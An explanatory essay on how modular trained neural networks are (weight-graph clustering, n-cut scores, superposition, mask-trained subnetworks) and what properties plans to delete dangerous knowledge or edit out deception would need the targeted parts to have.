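# How modular trained neural networks are, and which AI safety plans depend on it

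## What modularity means and what a safety plan can demand of it

A system is modular when it divides into parts that each do a distinct job and interact only weakly. A desktop computer is fairly modular because its owner can swap the hard drive without touching the screen. Neural networks are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether they are modular after training is an empirical question, and much AI safety work depends on the answer. Plans to cut dangerous knowledge out of a model, remove a tendency to deceive, or exchange one goal for another all rest on the assumption that there is a part to cut out or exchange.

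Sun and Guyon (2023) found no agreed definition of modularity in their survey of the field, *Modularity in Deep Learning*. Depending on the discipline, researchers use the word to mean that modules interact little, that each has a specialty, or that engineers can reuse, recombine or replace them. Sun and Guyon also call separable sub-tasks an implicit prerequisite of model editing, which means changing one thing a trained network does while leaving the rest alone.

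### How a network is built

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a row of neurons that work in parallel, and their activations feed the next layer.

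Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, works out for every weight which direction of change would lower that loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. This is gradient descent, and fine-tuning continues it on narrower data. The loss ordinarily scores only the network's outputs. It does not reward keeping two jobs separate inside the network, so any modularity that develops is a by-product.

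Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

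where $h$ is the content of the stream. The attention step consists of several attention heads whose outputs add up; each head mainly carries information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately, and often seems to be where the network retrieves facts.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Two heads that write to separate directions in the stream can work without affecting each other, which favors modularity. But every later layer can read whatever any earlier layer wrote, so the architecture rules out few interactions. Engineers also chose the division into heads and blocks, so it doesn't show that each block learned a separate function.

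### Three claims under one word

Structural modularity is the claim that connections are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them. Functional modularity is the claim that different parts of the network matter for different tasks. Researchers usually check this by ablating a part (switching it off or replacing its activity) and seeing which tasks suffer. Localization is the claim that a particular function or piece of knowledge sits in a particular place. People often conflate these claims, but a network of four neurons is enough to show that they differ.

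Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has two tasks, repeating $x$ at its first output and $y$ at its second. Group P has two neurons that each hold a copy of $x$, and the first output averages them. Group Q does the same for $y$ and the second output. All three claims hold for this network.

Now add a connection of weight +5 from P's first neuron to a neuron in Q, and one of −5 from P's second neuron to the same place. Both carry $x$, so the two signals cancel and the outputs stay as they were. The heaviest weights in the network now run between the groups, and structural modularity is gone. Functional modularity survives, because switching off the whole of P still ruins only the first task. (Switching off just one of P's neurons breaks the cancellation and spoils the second task too. Even here, a lot hangs on which part the experimenter picks.)

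In the opposite case, P and Q are densely connected groups of a hundred neurons each, and both groups receive both numbers and supply half of each answer. Hardly any weight crosses between them, yet switching off either one halves both outputs. Localization can also hold without functional modularity. If we change the second task in the original four-neuron example to $x + y$, and Q receives $x$ from P, a search for the neurons that hold $x$ succeeds because they are all in P, but removing P now damages both tasks.

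Structure without specialization also turns up in networks that nobody wired by hand to show it. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained pairs of 25-neuron modules, each of which saw its own handwritten digit. The task required each module to recognize its digit and to learn a single bit from the other, roughly whether that digit was odd or even. The experimenters controlled the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules, which fixes a standard score of structural modularity:

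$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The maximum score is 0.5. Even above 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only as the score neared its maximum, and three different measures of specialization agreed on this. These are toy networks, so the result doesn't establish how large models behave. But it shows that cleanly divided wiring is poor evidence on its own that modules do different jobs.

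Some work measures function from neurons' activity instead of from the effects of damaging the network. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes one modularity score from a network's weights and another from correlations between its neurons' activations. Correlation shows which neurons are active together, but a plan to remove something from a network needs stronger evidence, that a task depends on those neurons.

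### What counts as a part

So far the parts have been groups of neurons. Dividing a language model this way often works badly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features of the input, such as a language and a topic.

One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two yes-or-no features. The number is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is zero, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, this happens in one in 10,000 inputs, so rare features can share a number with few errors.

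Gradient descent can produce this trade-off. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks represented only the two most important. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, with some interference. Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

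When features are in superposition, deleting one also damages others by a measurable amount. Zeroing $h$ in the example above destroys both features. If three features are stored as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, erasing everything along one of those directions also removes a quarter of the squared strength of each of the other two.

Neurons can also look mixed for a more benign reason. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still don't overlap. Ablating neurons will then miss the modularity that ablating the right directions would reveal.

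Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this in small recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) trained on eleven tasks. For a pair of tasks they ablated one part and then another, and scored the outcome with a double dissociation index:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\ 0\big)$$

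Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the accuracy losses on the task that each ablation targets, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the losses on the other task. The index is near 1 when each ablation greatly reduces accuracy on its target task and barely affects the other. In networks with the nonlinear function tanh, the index was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons, 0.37 when the experimenters could first rotate the activations, and 0.47 when they could also stretch and skew them. In networks with softplus instead, even sets of neurons scored 0.59.

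So the same network can count as modular or not depending on the unit of analysis. But finding the right rotation required training data labelled by task, so a safety team would have to know in advance which two functions it wanted to separate. The ablations also covered only the recurrent networks. For vision and language models, the evidence is that similar items sit near each other in the separated directions, which is much weaker than showing that one ability fails while another survives.

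Attention heads have the same problem as neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model into many small pieces that add up to the original, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads. A "part" could therefore also be a parameter component, a vector of weights meant to carry one mechanism. It could also be a circuit, a small set of components and connections that suffices for the network's behaviour on one task.

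### Five demands

A safety plan that acts on a part of a network can ask five things of it.

The part should be *findable*, meaning that some procedure can locate it. A developer who wants a model to forget how to culture a pathogen has to know which of its several billion weights to change.

The module should be *selective*, so that removing it harms little else. An edit is not selective if it deletes the pathogen protocol but also leaves the model unable to explain vaccines to a nurse.

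It should be *complete*, meaning that nothing outside it does the same job. A model might store one copy of a recipe learned from English text and another learned from Chinese text. If only the English copy is deleted, users can still get the recipe by asking in Chinese. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal modular network that would satisfy both of these demands, in which a single group of neurons carries out each sub-task and each group carries out only one.

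The removal should be *durable*, meaning that the function does not return. Suppose a company removes a model's ability to write phishing emails and publishes the weights. If someone can restore that ability by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred ordinary marketing emails, the removal was not durable.

Last, the part may have to be *replaceable*, so that the rest of the network uses new content put in its place. For example, if an engineer overwrites the name of a firm's chief executive, the replacement has failed if the model gives the new name when asked directly but still addresses letters to the old one.

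Meeting one demand doesn't ensure that the others are met. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism, and even confirming by experiment that it causes a behaviour, does not guarantee reliable control over that behaviour.

Three safety plans combine the five demands differently. Deleting dangerous knowledge where a model stores it requires a store that is findable, selective, complete and durable. Removing deception by editing the network requires the same four properties in whatever produces deception. Completeness is especially important here, because a single surviving route may be enough for the model to deceive. Replacing the goal of an internal search, so that the model plans toward a different end, requires all five.

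### A worked example

Suppose a network answers four-choice questions in arithmetic, French and chemistry, and gets 90% right in each. Guessing would score 25%, so an ablation that wipes out a subject should cost about 65 points. An experimenter divides the network into parts A, B and C, switches each off in turn, and then switches off B and C together. The (invented) losses, in percentage points, are:

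| Part switched off | Arithmetic | French | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 55 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| B and C | 5 | 57 | 64 |

Arithmetic depends on part A and French depends on part B, so both can be located. Chemistry can't be located in any one of these three parts, though dividing the network differently, for instance by directions, might reveal a single part that it depends on.

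Each row shows how selective a removal is. Removing A lowers the arithmetic score by 62 points and any other score by at most 3. Removing B to get rid of French also lowers chemistry by 20 points. The double dissociation index for A and B, on arithmetic and French, is 0.55 − 0.04 = 0.51, which looks good but leaves out chemistry. For B and C, on French and chemistry, the index is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. A good score on two tasks doesn't guarantee that a third is unaffected, and people use real models for thousands of tasks.

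Without A, the network gets 28% in arithmetic, close to guessing, so little outside A does that job. Without C, it still gets 66% in chemistry, well above guessing. Removing B and C separately lowers the chemistry score by a total of 44 points, but removing them together lowers it by 64, which suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Removing chemistry therefore requires removing both, which also removes French. The result for A holds only for the questions in the test. A second copy of the arithmetic skill that responds only to some other phrasing would not show up in the table.

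The table doesn't show how durable the removal is, because every entry describes the network at one moment. Two networks could produce identical tables, yet after a hundred steps of fine-tuning on sums, one might be back at 85% and the other at 40%. Testing durability therefore requires fine-tuning the network. The result should be compared with that of a network that never learned arithmetic, since almost any network will learn it with enough training.

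Testing replaceability takes another experiment, because ablation removes a part without substituting another. The experimenter could replace A with a part that calculates in base eight and check whether the network now gives base-eight answers, including in word problems, where A's result has to pass through other parts. A part can be findable, selective and complete but not replaceable, if the rest of the network can use its output only in the format that the original training happened to produce.

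## Clustering the graph of weights

One way to look for modules is to have a program search a network's weights for structural modularity, which requires no test data and ignores what the network does. Filan's motive in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024) is to read trained networks as multi-step computer programs, partly to foresee which goals they would pursue in new situations. That seems to require parts that work independently enough for a researcher to study each alone.

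### From a network to a score

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a network into a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each neuron becomes a point, as does each input pixel and output. Two neurons in adjacent layers are joined by an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so weights of −3 and +3 give the same edge weight. The graph leaves out the constants that neurons add to their sums. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each point is a channel (the output of one filter), and the weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that link them.

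They then divide the points into $k$ groups and score the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges between group $X_i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the edge weights attached to each neuron in the group, so an edge with both ends in the group counts twice.

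Suppose a graph has 20 units of edge weight and is split into two groups. If each group has 9 units of internal weight and 2 units cross between them, each group's volume is 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, because internal connections have both ends in the group and count twice. The n-cut is then 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If each group has 5 units of internal weight and 10 units cross, the volumes are still 20, but the n-cut is 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, $k$, gives a probability. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the connection ends at its neurons with probability proportional to weight, this is the chance that the connection leaves the group. It is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

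Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for a large graph, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. Let $A$ be the table of edge weights and $D$ a diagonal table holding each neuron's total edge weight. The algorithm finds the $k$ solutions of

$$(D-A)\,u=\lambda D\,u$$

with the smallest $\lambda$. Each solution $u$ gives every neuron one number. If $u$ is scaled so that $u^{\top}Du=1$, then

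$$\lambda=\sum_{\text{edges } ij}A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2$$

so a small $\lambda$ means that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. With $k$ solutions, every neuron has $k$ coordinates, and a standard procedure called k-means groups the neurons whose coordinates lie close together. Filan and colleagues set $k$ to 12.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

A low n-cut doesn't prove that training arranged the weights into groups. If most weights are near zero and a few are large, almost any arrangement of them can be split into groups by cutting little total weight. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer at random, cluster the result, and repeat this 50 times. They use the network's n-cut to measure absolute clusterability, and compare it with the n-cuts of the shuffled networks to measure relative clusterability.

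Two training techniques matter in the results. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Pruning deletes the smallest weights while training continues, here until 90% are gone. The smaller networks learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small color photographs (CIFAR-10). Other researchers had trained the larger networks, from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

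| Network and training | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
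| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1 of 1 |

The fully connected networks are consistently more clusterable than random shuffles of their own weights, and dropout widens the gap. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 are clearly more clusterable than their shuffles with both dropout and pruning, but less clusterable with only one of the two. Dropout is standard practice but pruning isn't, so the VGG networks that beat their shuffles are slightly unusual.

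Each of the six ImageNet models has a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. But a network's shuffles have such similar n-cuts that even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. ResNet-50's n-cut is only about 1.4% below the average of its shuffles. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffles average 2.94, so training added little to the modularity of the architecture. Depth probably lowers the n-cut too, since a network with dozens of layers has many places where a cut between one stretch of layers and the next adds little to the total.

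In absolute terms, even the clusterable networks are far from being divided into separate parts. The fully connected MNIST networks trained with dropout and pruning score 8.35 on average, which means that about 70% of the connection weight attached to a typical cluster leaves it. Before training, the figure is about 86%. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four clusters and found 43% to 50% for digits and clothing. Despite its title, it describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". When Filan and colleagues used only two clusters, none of the 40 pruned networks they tested was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. The wiring of those networks would not help a safety plan that involves cutting a network into a dangerous part and a safe part.

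### Whether the clusters do different jobs

To learn whether clusters like these have distinct functions, Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They switched each piece off and measured how far accuracy fell and how unevenly the drop was spread across classes, since switching off a piece devoted to recognizing trucks should reduce accuracy most on trucks. They also generated an image to excite the whole piece as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite the whole piece, its neurons probably respond to related features.

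More clusters than chance would predict ranked among the most important of their comparison sets, but the average cluster was not consistently more important than random neurons. On a scale where 1 means parity with random neurons, the average importance of weight-based clusters was 1.21 in VGG-16 and 0.68 in the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The clusters did poorly on the class test. In VGG-16 they were more important overall than random neurons, but the damage from removing them varied *less* between classes, at 0.79 on the same scale. They would therefore be a poor guide for deleting the ability to recognize one class while leaving the others intact. The clusters did better on the image test, where single images excited them more strongly than random sets of neurons in most of the networks. Some of this is expected, because two neurons in one layer tend to land in the same cluster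 when they share strong connections to the same neighbors, and an image that excites those neighbors will often excite both.

In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) describe image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan adds in his thesis that not all the groups are important and coherent, which fits the numbers above better. Clustering seems most useful as a screening tool for choosing groups to study more closely.

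All of this concerns image classifiers. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, extended the search to language models, working on one table of weights at a time. They cluster the neurons on both sides of the table and compute the share of squared weight that stays within matching clusters:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

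Completely separate clusters score 1, and $k$ equal clusters chosen at random score about $1/k$. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two clusters, compared with 0.50 by chance, and 0.24 with four, compared with 0.25. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also scored about 0.6 with two clusters. Golechha and colleagues call such clusters highly enmeshed.

They then tried to produce separation by changing the training objective. They assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily and trained the network to minimize

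$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much separation counts against performance. This worked very well on the wiring. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia-70m scored 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) became completely separable and still solved the task.

The penalty also made circuits smaller. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that didn't contribute to recognizing it and counted what was left. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the separated one. The connections that the penalty discourages are a tiny fraction of this network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting them can't alone explain the difference. Smaller circuits would help a researcher who has to trace a computation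 by hand.

But separating the wiring did not make the clusters more specialized. On CIFAR-10, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for a class, such as trucks, but so were some groups in networks trained without the penalty. When Google's language model Gemma was fine-tuned on chemistry questions, hardly any cluster specialized in a category of question with or without the penalty, and the model performed worse with it. When only one cluster in a layer of the separated GPT-2 was left on, the model failed on 80% of the samples it had handled correctly when intact.

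These results are compatible with the digit experiments of Béna and Goodman, which Sun and Guyon cite as evidence that enforced sparse connections lead to specialization. In those experiments, each module received its own digit, and strong specialization appeared only when almost no connections were left between modules. The clusters in a transformer layer all read from and write to the same stream of information, so blocking direct connections between them does little to make them specialize. Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have been looking for specialization at the wrong level of granularity. They may be right, but nobody has yet found the parts that a plan to remove dangerous knowledge would need to target.

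### What the graph leaves out

The most serious objection to clustering weights is that one function corresponds to many graphs. For any positive $c$, ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. So if a hidden neuron has incoming weights $w$, constant $b$ and an outgoing weight $v$, then

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x+c\,b)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$$

Multiplying everything that enters the neuron by $c$ and dividing everything that leaves it by $c$ changes the graph's edge weights but not the network's behavior.

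For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each input feeds only its own hidden neuron, each hidden neuron feeds both outputs, and all six weights are 1. If we cut this network into a left half and a right half, the weights inside each half sum to 2 and the weights crossing the cut sum to 2, so the n-cut is 2/6 + 2/6, or about 0.67. If we then set $c$ to 10 for both hidden neurons, the internal weight of each half rises to 10.1, the crossing weight falls to 0.2, and the n-cut drops to about 0.02. By this measure the network is now almost perfectly modular, even though each output still depends equally on both halves.

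Filan and colleagues note that such rescalings "do not make the network any more modular in any real sense". When they train networks with a penalty that encourages clusterability, they reset the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights after every step, so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. But they describe this correction only for the penalty. The n-cuts of ordinary networks, including those in the table above, come from the trained weights without it.

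Comparing a network with its shuffles doesn't remove the problem. A neuron with a large $c$ has large incoming weights and small outgoing ones, and shuffling scatters those weights among its neighbors. The trained network could therefore differ from its shuffles only because its neurons have different scales.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because training doesn't choose scales at random. L2 regularization, a common technique, penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and for a given function that penalty is lowest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall. Hod and colleagues also built a second kind of graph from the correlations between neurons' activity. They ranked each neuron's activations before correlating them, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a ranking, so rescaling doesn't affect these graphs. The clusters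 from the two kinds of graph did about equally well on their tests. That suggests the groups aren't merely a product of scale, although any particular n-cut could still depend on it. A simple fix would be to normalize every network before clustering it and see whether the table changes.

A graph of weights also contains no information about the data. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the connections from those pixels never carry a signal. In a network trained without pruning or regularization, these connections keep their random starting values and are included in the graph like any others. Taking absolute values of the weights also discards their signs, so two strong connections that cancel each other look like two strong links between groups.

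Transformers are harder to represent as a graph. Filan and colleagues draw edges between adjacent layers, but a transformer's layers all read from and write to a shared residual stream. If each position in the stream becomes a point in the graph, the points connect to everything. The positions are also arbitrary, because if we again leave out the rescaling step, an engineer could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust every layer to match, and get the same outputs from a completely different graph. Drawing edges directly between layers instead would connect every layer to every later one. Hod and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in ResNets, where signals can skip layers, and treated a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons. Golechha and colleagues avoid the stream by clustering one table of weights at a time, but then a cluster in one layer need not match any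 cluster in the next. They point out that finding modules several layers deep would require matching clusters throughout.

### Why modules might form

Biologists have asked for decades why evolved systems such as brains are modular, and their answers suggest when trained networks might be. One answer is that connections use resources. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this by evolving small networks through random mutation and selection. The task was to tell from eight pixels whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Selection rewarded only accuracy in one set of trials and also penalized long connections in the other.

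After 25,000 generations, the networks that paid for connections scored 0.42 on a standard measure of structural modularity, against 0.18 for the rest. In 56% of those trials the most modular division of the network put the left and right inputs in different modules, which never happened when only accuracy counted. Clune and colleagues also found many tangled networks that performed perfectly, so accuracy alone gave evolution no reason to prefer the tidy ones. Gradient descent is in the same position whenever the loss scores only outputs. (Ordinary training doesn't charge for distance either. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains, because swapping two neurons within a layer leaves the usual training objectives unchanged.)

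In one of their control experiments, connection costs raised the modularity score even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once and so had no natural sub-tasks. The resulting groups can't all have corresponded to separate sub-tasks.

Filan and colleagues used pruning because it resembles a connection cost, and the results support the theory only in part. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST with dropout, pruning increased the gap between the networks and their shuffles from about 0.3 to 0.9. VGG networks with dropout were more clusterable than their shuffles only after pruning. In small convolutional networks, pruning didn't increase clusterability relative to shuffles. L1 regularization, which penalizes the total absolute weight and is perhaps the closest thing to a connection cost in ordinary training, often had the opposite of the predicted effect. Fully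 connected MNIST networks trained with L1 and pruning had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. On a different task, computing many polynomials at once, L1 and pruning produced networks that were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

Pruning alone doesn't explain the clustering. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on random images with random labels. When there were too many images to memorize, the networks did not become more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and after pruning all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. So clusterability develops as networks learn, even when they are only memorizing random labels.

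If modules reflect separable sub-tasks, a task that divides into separate parts should produce more modules. Filan and colleagues tested this by placing two narrow digits side by side in one image. In one version, the digits always belonged to the same class and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which it could do by reading each half separately and combining the results. After pruning, the n-cuts of the networks that added were 0.72 below those of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 for the other networks. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35 respectively, and the networks with the separable task had higher n-cuts in absolute terms. The effect is in the predicted direction but weak, and an n-cut can't show whether one cluster read the left half.

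Filan and colleagues also expected that a network trained on two kinds of image would develop a separate region for each, making it more clusterable than a network trained on either kind alone. They tested this by mixing digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. Without dropout, the mixture instead fell between the two, with an average n-cut of 7.96, compared with 8.88 for digits and 7.36 for lines. They warn that the line images are artificial, but the result is still a bad sign for the hope that a model trained on many subjects will develop a separate region for each.

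The main alternative to the cost theory, proposed by Kashtan and Alon in 2005, is that modules arise when goals keep changing but share sub-problems. If the goal alternates between detecting objects on both sides and detecting an object on at least one side, a network with separate left and right detectors only has to change how it combines them. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives a mathematical model of how such changes can produce modules and speed up evolution. Clune and colleagues found that changing goals and connection costs together produced more modularity than costs alone, but that changing goals had a weak effect when the changes came too slowly.

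The side-by-side digits don't test this theory, because each network had one fixed goal throughout training. The mixture of digits and lines doesn't test it either, because the network learned both at once instead of switching between them.

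## Subnetworks isolated by masks

Mask training, unlike clustering, starts from a task. It freezes the trained weights and searches for a small set of them that still performs the task when the rest are set to zero. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used this method to test functional modularity. They masked individual weights instead of whole neurons because two computations can share a neuron but use different weights.

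### How to train a mask

A mask gives each weight $w_i$ a bit $b_i$, and the masked network runs with the weights $b_i w_i$. Gradient descent can't adjust a bit directly, because there are no small steps between 0 and 1. The training program therefore gives each weight a score $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it:

$$\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Csordás and colleagues start every score at a value that keeps the weight 90% of the time. At each step, the program draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for every weight and computes

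$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)$$

The program keeps the weight if $s_i$ is above 0.5, which happens with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. The network runs with this binary choice, but the program computes the gradient as if the choice were $s_i$, which varies smoothly with the score. The mask has to be binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so build a function that the network never had.

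The program then adjusts the scores to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}}(b\odot w)+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying weight by weight. The second term pushes every score down at the same rate, $\alpha$. A score stays high only if dropping its weight would raise the task loss enough to push back. When training ends, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. The result depends on $\alpha$. If it is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks can appear to share more than they do.

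If the masked network still performs the task, the weights it kept are sufficient. This doesn't prove that the full network performs the task the same way, since other weights might contribute when they are present, or that no other subnetwork would suffice. If a network contains two identical adders, the penalty favors dropping one, and which one is dropped is random. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks for the same task on small image classifiers. On average, both masks kept 93% of the weights that at least one of them kept. This overlap is reassuring, but they trained these networks without dropout, and they expect dropout to encourage redundant copies.

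The experimenter can learn more by inverting the mask, which means deleting the weights it kept and running the network on the rest. If the network then fails at the target task, the remaining weights can't do it alone, which is evidence that the subnetwork is complete. Removing the subnetwork is selective if the network can still do other tasks.

### One operation in two places

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different functions (specialization) and the same weights whenever the same function recurs (reuse).

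To test specialization, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), with an extra input that specified the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in between. With only its addition weights, a feedforward network (one without loops) tended to add even when told to multiply. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

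They found specialization in image classifiers too. They trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that it would drop any weights needed only for the tenth. Accuracy fell sharply on the tenth class and barely changed on the others. Without its airplane weights, a network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. Clusters of connected neurons did poorly on a similar test, so a network can have weights devoted to one class even when clustering its neurons by their connections doesn't reveal them.

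To test whether networks reuse weights for the same operation, networks were trained to take four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and output $a+b$ and $c+d$ modulo 100. They learned a separate adder for each pair, although one could have served both. The table gives accuracy after deleting the weights that one of the sums needed. Guessing would score 1%.

| Weights deleted | Feedforward: $a+b$ | Feedforward: $c+d$ | LSTM: $a+b$ | LSTM: $c+d$ |
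|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The method can detect sharing when it exists. When Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same form, the masks showed almost complete sharing there. They argue that the network learned separate adders because routing is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, the network has to convert both pairs to the same format and then send each answer to the right output. In another experiment, networks learned a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. A new first layer would have been enough for each task, but the networks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier tasks until they ran out of free weights.

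When a network stores separate copies of an operation, deleting one leaves the others working. A developer who tried to remove addition from the LSTM and tested it only on $a+b$ would see accuracy fall to 2%, but the network would still add $c$ and $d$ perfectly. Transformers can also need copies because each layer has its own weights. To compute $a \times b \times c$ in one pass, a transformer has to finish the first multiplication before starting the second, so the two have to happen in different layers.

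It is unclear how far the result on adders extends to large language models. Csordás and colleagues found that how many weights two tasks shared depended more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar. A language model's inputs and outputs are all tokens, which might encourage more sharing than the adders' four separate inputs did.

### Masks on untrained networks

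Training a mask can also create an ability instead of finding one, even though it doesn't change the value of any weight. In a 2019 study discussed by Csordás and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues froze networks with random weights and got well above chance performance just by choosing which weights to keep. To see why this is possible, suppose 20 parallel connections carry the same input to the same output, with random weights between −1 and 1. There are about a million ways to keep some and delete the rest, and one of them will almost certainly give a total within 0.0001 of a target such as 0.7.

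Every mask study needs controls. The experimenter should train a mask with the same penalty on an untrained copy of the network, and another on the trained network for an arbitrary task, such as random labels. If a mask for addition scores 100% and the controls score 5%, the trained network probably contained an adder. If the controls score 90%, the addition mask's score is little evidence that it did.

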